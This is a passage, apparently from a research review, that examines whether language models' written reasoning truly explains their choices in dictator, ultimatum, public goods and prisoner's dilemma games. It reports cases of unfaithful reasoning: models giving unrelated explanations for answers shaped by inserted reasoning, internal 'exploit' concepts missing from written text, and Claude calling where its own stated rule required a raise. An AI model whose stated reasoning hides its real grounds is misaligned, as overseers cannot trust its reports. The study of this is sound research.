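where pₒ is the share of texts on which the labellers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each labeller finds self-interest in 90% of explanations. Two labellers who assigned the label at random at that rate would still agree on 82% of the texts, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

Leng and Yuan refined their labelling until it matched human labels, and a research assistant checked 100 of the texts. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mention manual validation. Neither study reports how often its labels agreed with people's. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was both a labeller and a player, so it labelled some of its own explanations.

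Random errors in labelling reasons usually make the link between reasons and choices look weaker than it is, but errors that depend on the choice can make it look stronger. These errors can arise because written reasoning often includes its conclusion, and a labeller who reads "so B2 is the better option" may pick a reason that fits B2.

### Predicting choices between two allocations

Leng and Yuan provide early evidence from models available in 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, four Llama models and two Mistral models. In their dictator game, the model chose between two fixed splits instead of dividing the points freely. For example, one option might give the model 600 points and Person A 200, while the other gave each of them 400. Each payoff was 0, 200, 400 or 600 points. Leng and Yuan prompted the models to reason briefly, step by step, before answering.

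Leaving out pairs of identical options, this gives 240 games. Each model played each game five times at a temperature of 0.2. The researchers also used three variants:

- Group identity: the prompt said whether Person A belonged to the model's own group, for example because both had drawn the same colour from an envelope.
- Direct reciprocity: Person A had already made a choice that helped or harmed the model's player.
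- Indirect reciprocity: Person A had helped or harmed someone else.

Most models gave some weight to the other player's payoff. Self-interest was the most common value in their reasoning, and it appeared in almost every Llama 3 8B reply to the basic game.

Leng and Yuan then trained XGBoost, a standard program that combines many small decision trees, to predict each choice. They kept all repeats of a game together, so no test game appeared in the training data. The table gives the percentage of choices it predicted correctly.

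| Model | Basic game | Group identity | Direct reciprocity | Indirect reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9 | 84.9 | 78.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4 | 97.8 | 96.7 | 77.8 | 87.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.2 | 86.3 | 82.8 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 82.5 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.5 | 87.0 | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 95.8 | 94.0 | 89.4 | 92.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.9 | 84.1 | 74.5 | 85.8 |
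| Mixtral 8x7B | 92.4 | 88.4 | 82.5 | 85.2 |

Accuracy exceeds 90% in only 9 of these 32 cases, although Leng and Yuan write that it does for most games and models. They conclude that the written reasoning is meaningful and relevant to the choice.

The accuracy figures can't support that conclusion, because the program received the payoffs as well as the reasons. As in tests of counterfactual simulatability, the relevant measure is how much adding the reasons improves accuracy, and the study doesn't report accuracy with the payoffs alone.

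Such a baseline could be high. In 168 of the 240 basic games, one option is better for at least one player and no worse for the other. Unless the researchers left those games out of the prediction, a predictor could get most answers right from the payoffs alone.

The reciprocity games contain fewer easy cases because they exclude every game in which one option is better for both players, or better for the model and no worse for Person A. The players' interests conflict in 72 of the remaining 120 games (60%), compared with 30% of the basic set. GPT-4's drop from 97.8% to 77.8% may therefore reflect harder games rather than a weaker link between its reasons and its choices. The listed predictors also omit whether Person A had helped or harmed anyone, which could matter a great deal in these games.

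Even a large gain over the baseline would not rule out post hoc rationalization. If a model chose the generous option first and then wrote reasons to fit it, those reasons would predict the choice very well.

### Does mentioning a value change the choice?

Leng and Yuan also compared replies to the same prompt, which removes the problem with the payoffs. They estimated

P(generous choice) = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + η

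where each w is 1 if the reply mentions a particular value and 0 if it doesn't, each φ (phi) is the change in probability that goes with mentioning that value, and η (eta) is a separate constant for every prompt. The constant absorbs anything about a game that makes generosity more or less likely.

In the basic game, both GPT models and both Llama 3 models chose generously about 30 percentage points more often when they mentioned social welfare, meaning the players' total payoff, and Mistral 7B did so about 16 points more often. The GPT models chose generously 15 to 25 points less often when they mentioned self-interest. In the direct reciprocity game, every model except GPT-4 chose generously 16 to 42 points more often when it mentioned wanting to repay a kindness.

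Leng and Yuan argue that these relationships can be considered causal because the prompt is fixed and the remaining variation comes from random sampling of the text. Part of this argument is right. Two replies to the same prompt can differ only because the software drew different tokens, so if the probability of a generous choice differs between them just before the answer, the text written up to that point must be the cause.

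A labelled value that predicts a choice may not be responsible for it. The value may appear together with other wording that matters more, such as an early announcement of the choice. Suppose half of a model's replies open with "B2 looks better", where B2 is the generous option, half open with "B1 looks better", and the final choice always matches the opening. Suppose also that the model then mentions social welfare in 65% of the replies that open with B2 and 35% of those that open with B1.

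In this example, 65% of the replies that mention social welfare end in the generous choice, compared with 35% of those that don't. The regression would estimate an effect of 30 points, even though deleting every mention of social welfare would have no effect on the choices. The estimate would be the same if the mentions did cause a 30-point difference. To tell these two cases apart, a researcher has to delete or replace the mentions and see whether the choices change.

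Leng and Yuan's diagrams of GPT-4's reasoning leave the same ambiguity. They ran one game 200 times at a temperature of 1 and traced the sequence of labels in each reply. The label just before the decision was especially informative about the choice. In the version where both players belonged to the same group, all six replies on one branch went from cooperation within the group to the generous option, and all five on another went from self-interest to the selfish option. The last consideration may have determined the choice, or the last sentence may already have stated the choice in other words.

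The method also can't test a reason that a model almost always gives, because there are too few replies without it for comparison. Llama 3 8B mentioned self-interest in practically every reply to the basic game, so the regression can't estimate how much self-interest affected its choices.

### Cooperative reasons in a public goods game

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied the reasons that models gave over repeated rounds of a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common fund. The researchers multiplied the contributions by α and divided the result equally, so player i earned

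e − cᵢ + α(c₁ + … + c_N)/N

where e is the player's endowment, cᵢ is that player's contribution and N is the number of players in the group. Each of seven copies of a model received 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds, and α was 1.6. If all seven were in one group, a contributed token returned only 0.23 tokens to its contributor but 1.6 to the group. Before each contribution, players chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without such powers.

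The codebook had 15 reasons in four families:

- Economic: maximizing payoffs, playing a Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone), free-riding on others' contributions, and being satisfied with the current payoff.
- Social: encouraging cooperation, following norms, protecting a reputation, moral considerations and emotions.
- Risk: avoiding uncertainty, complexity or retaliation.
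- Control and strategy: influencing the game, experimenting, and sticking with earlier choices.

The researchers grouped the models by how their contributions changed over time and compared the reasons they gave. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B formed a cooperative group. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason before answering, was the only model whose cooperation collapsed. The table shows how often each reason appeared in the models' explanations of their contributions.

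| Reason | Four cooperative models | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging cooperation | 91.5% | 28.1% |
| Free-riding | 0.1% | 28.3% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.6% | 35.9% |
| Any economic reason | 86.4% | 92.0% |

Reasons and behaviour match across models, in that the cooperative models talked about cooperation and o1-mini talked about free-riding. But this compares models, not one model's choices, and it would look the same if each model had a fixed way of talking and a separate, fixed level of contribution. The study doesn't report whether o1-mini contributed more in rounds where it mentioned cooperation, which a researcher would need to know to predict its choices from its reasons.

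Some percentages for other reasons are identical across groups, down to the decimal. They are probably pooled estimates, so they can't support comparisons between groups.

Economic reasons barely distinguish the two groups. Llama 3.3 70B explained a contribution of all 20 tokens as a way to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, those 20 tokens would return about 4.6 to Llama. The other 15.4 would have to come from rewards or larger contributions by others, and Llama mentioned that its contribution might influence how others assigned rewards and punishments. Someone who saw only the label "payoff maximization" would be as likely to expect free-riding as a full contribution.

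Cooperative language is also a poor guide to how much a model contributes. At the low and medium reasoning settings, 72% of the explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini appealed to cooperation, but the model contributed only about half of its tokens on average. o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of cases, but only 28% of its explanations were labeled "free-riding".

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also changed the payoffs, in single runs. Llama contributed about 94% of its tokens whether the multiplier was 1.2, 1.6 or 2.5. This fits an appeal to the common good, but a model that contributes nearly everything out of habit would do the same. The average contribution of o1-mini fell from 27% of its tokens to 7% when the multiplier rose from 1.6 to 2.5, even though a contributor then lost less on each token. In a group of seven, a pure free-rider contributes nothing at any of these multipliers,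 and a player who cares about the group has more reason to contribute when the multiplier is higher. Neither free-riding nor concern for the group predicts the drop, though one run is too few to rule out chance.

In another check, the researchers retold the game as a community project, and the new prompt happened to put the contribution before the reasoning instead of after it. Llama still contributed 94% of its tokens. Reasoning written after the contribution can't have produced it, so Llama's contributions in the main experiment may not have depended on its written reasoning either.

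### Reasons that fit the payoffs but not the evidence

The August 2026 study by Kundu and colleagues is a better test of prediction because the researchers changed several features that the models' arguments depended on. Nine models played a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the other player nothing. The prompt also gave a percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own.

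If the other player copies the model's choice with probability s and otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2s points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. Several models wrote out this kind of calculation. With s at 40%, for example, Qwen 3.5 27B calculated 0.8 points for cooperating and 1 point for defecting, and it defected.

This argument is controversial because the other player's choice may be correlated with the model's without being caused by it, and some decision theorists hold that only causal effects should count. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that way, arguing that defecting earns more whatever the other player does, and it defected at every level of similarity. Its argument doesn't depend on similarity, so an observer who relied on it would have predicted these choices correctly.

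Six of the other models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at somewhere between 60% and 80%. The labeller checked the written reasoning for 17 justifications. One was superrationality, the idea that players who reason alike will reach the same decision and should take this into account. This justification became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of the traces.

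Maximizing one's own payoff was an important justification for every model whose reasoning Kundu and colleagues analysed, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. The researchers infer that the models cooperated largely because they believed cooperating served their own interests. But the prompt told the models to maximize their own points, so this justification may partly repeat the instruction.

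The changes to the payoffs provide stronger evidence. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and the models behaved much as before. The researchers then gave each player three extra points whenever the other cooperated. Mutual cooperation was now worth 5 points, so the threshold fell to 20%. A larger bonus lowered it to about 10%. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B now almost always cooperated once similarity reached 10 to 30%. The calculation in their reasoning correctly predicted the direction of the change and roughly predicted its size.

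A few traces that Kundu and colleagues picked by hand also let us compare replies to the same prompt. At 80% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different reasons for different choices. It cooperated in one reply after calculating 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and defected in another after arguing that defecting was always better. At 50% similarity, Kimi K2.6's calculation could not have predicted its choice, because two replies both found that the actions earned the same on average. It cooperated in one because cooperation could benefit both players, and defected in the other because defecting seemed safer.

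The models' reasons and choices no longer matched when the researchers changed the source of the similarity score. In further prompts, they told the models that the score was based on a particular test, such as a set of moral dilemmas, or on random die rolls or coin tosses. The argument for cooperating works only if the score is evidence about the other player's decision, and agreement between two random sequences provides no such evidence. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more as the random score rose. DeepSeek and Gemma largely ignored it, but they cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when it reached 100%.

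The wording also mattered. Gemma always cooperated when told the similarity was 80%, but when the prompt stated a difference instead, it cooperated only if the difference was zero, even though 20% different means the same as 80% similar. Three models also cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, so they had no number to use in the calculation.

An observer who believed the models' arguments would therefore have predicted their response to new payoffs quite well and their response to a worthless score badly. The calculation probably did influence the choices, but the word "similar" and a high number seem to have influenced them separately, in a way the calculation doesn't include.

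### Two places where reasoning can fail

A model's explanation can fail to match its choice in two ways. The model may draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from its reasons, or it may not act on the conclusion it drew. Wang's *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (June 2026) separated these failures in a study of Texas Hold'em poker.

The study used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Wang first looked for mismatches between conclusion and action by having a program search the written reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and compare the last one with the model's move. The program flagged contradictions in 26.4% of cases for Claude and 22.0% for Gemini, but most were false positives. It often picked out the wrong action when, for example, a model wrote that it could call but that raising was stronger.

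Some prompts told the models to state their decision on a separate line before making the move. When Wang used that line instead, the mismatch fell to 0.7% for Claude and 1.8% for Gemini. It was 1.4% for DeepSeek, though only 62% of DeepSeek's replies included the line. Studies of how models split money could also misread the stated decision, because a sentence like "an even split would be $50, but I'll offer $40" contains two amounts.

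Checking the step from reasons to conclusion required more structure. Wang had the models write four labelled lines before each move:

- Equity: the estimated chance of winning the hand.
- Pot odds: the amount needed to stay in, divided by what the pot would hold after paying it.
- Rule: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.
- Decision: fold, check, call or raise.

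In one reply, Claude gave an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. It correctly restated the rule, which required a raise, but then chose to call. It explained that the hand's "marginal strength" didn't justify raising.

Claude produced 1,928 complete replies in this format, and 62% of its moves agreed with a reference strategy that applies the rule to a simulated estimate of equity. Claude's own equity estimate was far off in 38% of the 653 disagreements that Wang could classify. In another 33% (218 cases), Claude had plausible numbers and the right rule but drew the wrong conclusion. The remaining 29% were close calls.

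Of the 218 misapplications, 99.5% were too cautious. Wang argues that an inability to compare numbers would have caused errors in both directions. That would be convincing if the rule had called for folding about as often as for raising, because mistakes can only be too cautious when it calls for raising and too bold when it calls for folding. The study doesn't report how often each case arose, so part of the imbalance may come from the mix of hands. The size of the errors is better evidence of a real tendency toward caution. On average, Claude's own equity figure exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.19, which is too large a gap to be a slip in a close comparison.

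Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically, without commenting on the quality of the hand, cut misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, which suggests that hedging caused many of them. DeepSeek misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of its complete replies, compared with 11.3% for Claude, so not all models share this tendency.

The prompt supplied the rule, and Claude had to restate it whether or not it would have used it. When Claude called with a "marginal" hand, its remark about marginal strength may have given its real reason, and restating the rule may have been a formality. In that case, the explanation Claude wrote after its decision was more faithful than the reasoning it wrote before.

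### The same design for splits

A researcher could adapt this design to the ultimatum game by asking the proposer to state its forecast, rule, conclusion and offer on separate lines. Suppose a model forecasts that responders will accept $40 nine times in ten and $50 every time, and its rule is to maximize its average payoff. As in the earlier example, it should conclude that $40 is the better offer. If it concludes that $50 is better, it has misapplied its rule, and if it concludes that $40 is better but offers $50, it has failed to act on its conclusion. The researcher can check the forecast separately against how often responders accept each amount.

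The model should supply the rule itself. If the prompt provided it, the experiment would test whether the model follows instructions, as the poker study partly does, rather than whether the model's own reason explains its choice.

In a dictator game, the model would not have to predict another player's choice, and multiplying its gift before the recipient gets it would make errors easy to interpret. Suppose a model with $100 writes that both players should end up with the same amount. It would then have to give $80 if the gift is multiplied by 0.25 and $20 if it is multiplied by 4. The model could give too much or too little in either game, which would avoid the problem with the cautious poker moves.

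| What pulls the gift away from the rule | Multiplier 0.25 (rule requires $80) | Multiplier 4 (rule requires $20) |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of halving | Below $80, towards $50 | Above $20, towards $50 |
| Extra generosity | Above $80 | Above $20 |
| Self-interest | Below $80 | Below $20 |

Researchers could not tell a habit of halving from generosity if they used only the multiplier of 4, or from self-interest if they used only 0.25.

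A model could pass all of these checks and still be rationalizing. Suppose it will offer $50 in the ultimatum game whatever it writes. It can estimate an 80% chance that a responder accepts $40, which makes that offer worth $48 on average, and conclude that $50 is best. The forecast, rule, conclusion and offer would all agree, but the offer would have determined the forecast. A researcher could detect this by asking for the chances of acceptance in a separate conversation that doesn't request an offer. If the model regularly gives $40 a 90% chance there but an 80% chance when it has to justify $50, it is fitting the forecast to the offer.

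Writing the four lines might also change the offer. Wang notes that the labelled format may make models behave differently than when they reason silently. A model that usually offers half, or $50, might offer $40 once it has to write down probabilities. Its reasons would match that offer, but they would not explain why it offers $50 when it isn't asked for reasons. The researcher should also compare the offers with the model's default split.

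## Whether writing out reasons changes the choice

Suppose a model gives away $50 in the dictator game when it replies with only a number, and $20 when it reasons in writing first. If this happens reliably, reasoning changes the gift, but the reason in the text may have nothing to do with the change. The model might write that the recipient did nothing to earn the money, when the gift fell only because a long analysis of a game resembles an economics textbook, where players keep what they can. In that case, the model would have given $20 whatever reason it wrote.

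Researchers compare answers with and without reasoning to find out whether reasoning changes choices. To test whether a stated reason is responsible for a choice, they have to change the reasoning text and see whether the choice changes accordingly.

### Cooperation with and without reasoning

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared answers with and without reasoning in a public goods game. GPT-4o was one of four players who each had 100 points and could contribute all or none of them. The game doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the players, so a contribution of 100 points returned only 50 to the contributor.

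Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Li and Shirado then had it write a set number of reasoning steps before its conclusion, and asked again whenever the number was wrong. Cooperation fell by about 60% with five or six steps, and was 33% with 15. Most of the drop came with the first few steps. In another condition, they asked GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and answer again, which cut cooperation by 57.7%.

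The study's title comes from a 2012 experiment in which people who decided quickly contributed more than people who took longer. Psychologists still disagree about how to interpret that result.

Li and Shirado also compared five pairs of models in which one model reasons at length before answering. The pairs played six games 100 times each, including the ultimatum game as responder. The table shows three of the results, with the result for the model without reasoning listed first. Gifts and minimum offers are averages out of 100 points.

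| Pair | Dictator's gift | Lowest offer accepted | Contributed to the public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 49.6, 42.0 | 10.0, 6.8 | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47.3, 29.7 | 9.2, 7.6 | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 48.8, 27.6 | 10.0, 21.9 | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41.0, 32.1 | 20.1, 22.1 | 99%, 93% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | 50.0, 9.9 | 27.5, 21.2 | 64%, 0% |

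In every pair, the model with reasoning gave less as dictator, contributed less, and cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma. But the averages can mislead. OpenAI's o1 gave nothing in 16% of its dictator games, and its mean of 42.0 and standard deviation of 18.3 are what we would see if it gave exactly half in the other 84%. Reasoning apparently left most of o1's gifts at half and reduced about one in six to nothing.

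Reasoning didn't consistently lower the minimum offer that models accepted as responders in the ultimatum game. The minimum fell in three pairs, but only slightly for the OpenAI and Gemini models, and it rose for DeepSeek and Claude. If reasoning simply made models more selfish, they should all accept lower offers. DeepSeek-R1 kept more as dictator than DeepSeek-V3 did and also demanded more as responder. A player who dislikes having less than the other player, but doesn't much mind having more, would do both.

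Three of the pairs compare separate models, which may differ in more than reasoning. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, list possible differences such as training data, size and safety training, and recommend switching reasoning on and off in a single model. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B pairs come closest to that design. Claude's average gift fell by 9 points and Qwen's by 40, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

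A model can still reason in its reply when reasoning is switched off. Li and Shirado's models could have done this because they were allowed to reply in plain text. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent it. They also forced direct answers by beginning the answer for the model and cutting it short after a few words. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the best of their 36 models by 16.0 points compared with these forced answers, but by only 2.7 points compared with answers given when they just asked for the answer alone. Comparisons in economic games could likewise underestimate the effect of reasoning if models reason in their replies.

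The problem is harder to avoid now that users can no longer switch off reasoning in flagship models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that a Gemini 3 model can still do some reasoning at its lowest setting.

Reasoning doesn't always favour defection either. De Melo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which can all reason before they answer, play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against simple programs. The models cooperated in 91% of rounds with a generous program and 18% with an extortionate one. Cooperation can raise a player's own score in a repeated game, so this is compatible with the single-round results, but if reasoning generally made models more selfish, it should have lowered cooperation with both programs.

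Reasoning changes little for some decisions. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that when models either complied with a request or refused it, turning on thinking left 70 to 97% of the outcomes unchanged.

### Other explanations for the change

GPT-4o's reasoning suggests that it cooperated less because it was pursuing self-interest. In a five-step example that Li and Shirado describe, the last step was to account for uncertainty and maximise self-interest, a goal that the prompt had not mentioned. If self-interest produced the choice, GPT-4o should contribute again when contributing earns it more points than keeping them. With four players, that happens when the multiplier is above four. At a multiplier of five, for example, a player who contributes 100 points gets 125 back. Li and Shirado kept the multiplier at two, so their results can't show whether GPT-4o would contribute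 under those conditions.

Li and Shirado found that o1 contributed somewhat more often when the players started with more points. This counts against a pure payoff argument, at least for o1, because a larger endowment multiplies every payoff by the same factor, and a player still gets back half of what they contribute.

The request for GPT-4o to reflect included an instruction to consider the outcomes, which draws attention to payoffs. Asking for a new answer may also imply that the old one was wrong. Either effect might have reduced cooperation, whatever arguments GPT-4o then produced.

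The order of the options could also affect the choice. Contributing was Option A in Li and Shirado's prompt, and they acknowledge that they did not randomise the order. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated how strongly an option's position affected the economic choices of four small models. Reasoning made the bias larger in three of them (from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, where zero means no bias) and reversed its direction in Qwen 3 8B. Part of the change in their choices therefore came from the order of the list, not from the arguments about money in their reasoning. Option order can't explain the smaller gifts in the dictator game, which had no lettered options.

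In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play four games, including a trust game, for up to 500 rounds. Cooperation often collapsed when the models could see more of the past, and the collapse was often milder when they did not write out their reasoning. To connect a kind of reasoning with a choice, the researchers then trained Mistral 7B on reasoning about long-term consequences in the public goods game. When the model could see 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, three of which were not in the training data.

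Liu and colleagues selected the training texts for their style of reasoning, not for the choice they reached, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. Mistral may therefore have learned to reason about the future, or it may simply have learned to cooperate. Training it on texts that justify cooperation in another way, such as by conformity, would help distinguish these two explanations.

### Editing the reasoning

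A researcher who has the full reasoning text can edit it and have the model choose again. The most common edit is to cut the reasoning off at some point and have the model answer immediately. The researcher then repeats this with later cutoff points. The table shows an invented example from a $100 dictator game.

| Last sentence before the cut | Average gift |
|---|---|
| None | $50 |
| "The recipient can't refuse." | $50 |
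| "An equal split would be fair." | $50 |
| "But nothing stops me from keeping more." | $30 |
| "I'll give $20." | $20 |

The gift changes only after the remark that nothing stops the model from keeping more, so this remark is a good candidate for the real reason. A researcher can test this by deleting the remark and leaving the other sentences in place. But if "I'll give $20" is one of them, the model can copy the number, and the test will show nothing. For this reason, *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), which edited reasoning about moves in a game, also removed every paragraph that stated the final decision. The test can also fail if two sentences make the same point, because removing either one leaves the choice unchanged even though the model relied on the point.

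Removing part of the written reasoning also makes the text shorter or less coherent, and a model may react to that alone. Researchers can check for this by replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of equal length. If the filler changes the choice as much as the removal does, the removal provides little evidence that the missing content affected the choice.

The opposite approach is to insert a reason. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted into the model's reasoning a thought about leaving out an item that almost always appears, such as Einstein. The share of lists that included the item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the inserted thought.

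Reasoning text can therefore change an answer greatly, but the reason in it may matter less than the instruction that comes with it. Some of the insertions gave a plausible reason for leaving out Einstein (political propaganda had misused his name) and others an absurd one (hatred of humans). Qwen3-235B still listed Einstein in 7% of cases with a plausible reason and 8% with an absurd one, so the decision to leave him out seems to have been enough. DeepSeek-R1 listed him more often after a plausible reason (44%) than after an absurd one (26%), the reverse of what we would expect if the model weighed the reasons.

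A sentence inserted into the models' reasoning had changed their answers, but when Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, the models usually gave an unrelated explanation. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the inserted reason in 14% of cases when it was plausible and 1% when it was absurd. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 71% and 18%.

### Beliefs and actions in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (November 2026), Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube cut and deleted a model's reasoning in an economic game. The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, played 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, 50 against each of five programs. Two programs always made the same move, and one moved at random. Tit-for-tat copied the model's previous move, and Grim cooperated until the model defected, then defected forever. Each player earned 3 points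 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player nothing.

The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model which program its opponent was and whether to cooperate or defect. They read the probability of each answer from the model's output. The table gives the results before any reasoning and after all of it. The last column gives the median point in the reasoning at which the belief about the opponent stopped changing.

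| Opponent | Identified correctly | Probability of the best action | Belief settled at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2%, then 88% | 27%, then 83% | 40% |
| Always defects | 91%, then 96% | 34%, then 94% | 29% |
| Random | 0%, then 26% | 32%, then 87% | 67% |
| Grim | 10%, then 21% | 41%, then 88% | 82% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49%, then 51% | 71%, then 35% | 88% |

Reasoning changed the choices here, mostly towards defection. Defecting is the best action against the random program and the two that always make the same choice, so the model did better against these three. Against tit-for-tat, where cooperating is best, the probability of defecting rose from 29% to 65%. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended up misidentifying the program, it had identified it correctly earlier in its reasoning.

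The model's action settled at a median of 98% of the way through its written reasoning, later than its belief did for every opponent. Changes in belief also predicted later changes in the action slightly better than changes in the action predicted later changes in belief. This is evidence against a simple form of post hoc rationalization, in which the model fixes its action at the start and then writes reasons to fit. If the model had done that, cutting its reasoning off early would already have produced the final action.

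The 98% figure probably places the choice too late, because it marks the point where the probability stops changing, and even a rise from likely to certain as the model writes its conclusion would count as a change. In one round against the program that always cooperates, the belief settled about halfway through. The probability of defecting jumped within about five sentences and stayed high until the end.

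Even if the model's belief about its opponent settles before its choice of action, the belief may not be the reason for the action. The model recognised the random program only 26% of the time but had an 87% probability of defecting against it, because it tends to defect when it is unsure. If it writes "I'll defect because this opponent always cooperates", it might well have defected without that belief.

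Researchers deleted single sentences from the model's reasoning and measured how much its predictions for the later sentences changed. Reviews of past rounds, guesses about the opponent and payoff calculations affected what came after them. A sentence can affect the rest of the reasoning in this way without changing the model's action.

The researchers also looked for concepts that the model didn't write down. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words the activity in a model's inner layers makes more likely in later text. At each token they recorded the 20 strongest candidates, then sorted the frequent ones into families. In 73.9% of the rounds where words such as "exploit" and "exploited" appeared in the readout, none of them appeared in the written reasoning. The figure was 96.9% for a family that included "sucker" and "naive", but 2.4% for words about reciprocity.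 In one round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared in the readout 605 tokens before the model wrote it.

Written reasoning can thus leave out a concept that is active while the model produces it. Whether exploitation influenced the action is less clear, because the researchers did not test whether suppressing the concept changed the action. With 20 candidates at every token of a long text, a family of related words also has many chances to appear. A model that writes "take advantage of me" has expressed the idea without using a listed word. The readout also does not show who is exploiting whom. Words about exploitation appeared in 23% of text segments against the program that always cooperates and 14% against the one that always defects, so some of them may concern taking advantage of the opponent rather than fear of being exploited.

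### Content and format

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, August 2026) used filler to study a different decision, whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. Cutting Qwen3-8B's reasoning in half reversed 27.7% of its decisions, but neutral filler of equal length reversed 40.3%, so the first result alone doesn't show that the missing half was decisive in those cases.

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose to speak almost every time, and nearly all the reversals were towards speaking. Disturbing the reasoning mostly returned the model to this default. The first half of the real reasoning made it somewhat less likely to speak, and the difference of 12.6 percentage points measures the influence of that half's content. Mendi and Bent describe this influence as modest. It was also unstable, with the difference ranging from −7 to 11 points in versions of the model that they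 had trained further.

The test may understate how much the content of the reasoning matters, because if the decisive content comes late, the first half contains little of it. Mendi and Bent trained statistical probes to predict the decision from the model's internal activity. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probes did about as well as a simple classifier given only the conversation, but at the end they were almost perfect.

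A dictator game would need the same control, because Qwen3-30B gave exactly half without reasoning and about 10% with it. If cutting its reasoning raised the gift to $50, the missing text might have contained the real reason for giving little, or the model might only have gone back to the half it gives without reasoning.

### Which steps look important and which are

Someone who can't rerun the model has to judge from the text which reasons mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (September 2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested such judgments, mostly on mathematics problems solved by small Qwen3 models. They had the model continue 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is

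P(same answer | text up to and including the step) − P(same answer | text before the step)

Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed this probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps met this standard. In one solution, two steps proposed checking for a mistake and looked equally important. One had no effect, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

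Language models did badly at identifying from the text which steps in a solution mattered. Measurement noise limited how high a model could score, and the best model not trained for the task reached only a ninth to a sixth of that limit. Models trained for the task reached about half of it when the solution was wrong, but only 10 to 20% when the solution was right. It may be just as hard to tell which reasons mattered in a model's explanation of how it split money, since a reader can't tell from a sentence about fairness whether the model would have chosen a different amount without it.

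Du and colleagues also tested moral judgments, which are closer to economic games. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of conflicts in which most readers had blamed the writer. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the writer was not to blame, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of responses contained such a step. The model still wrote out an argument, but the hint had already determined the answer in most cases.

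A reasoning step can score zero even when it states the real reason for the choice. Suppose a model would mention equality in every continuation of its reasoning and then give half. No single mention would raise the chance of giving half, because the model would have brought up equality anyway. Deleting all the mentions, or replacing them with a different principle, could still change how much the model gives.

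### From the prisoner's dilemma to splits, offers and returns

None of these studies edited the reasoning behind a dictator's gift, an ultimatum offer or a return in the trust game. Zhang and colleagues shifted Llama's dictator gifts by changing its internal activity, but Llama replied with only an integer, so it wrote no reasons to test.

Li and Shirado found that reasoning can change dictator gifts. In the ultimatum game, they measured only what responders would accept, so their results don't show how reasoning changes offers. A proposer who reasons might offer less out of self-interest, or more after considering the risk of rejection. The trust game in Liu and colleagues' study ran for hundreds of rounds, over which returning money can be profitable, so it is weak evidence of how much a model would return in a game played once.

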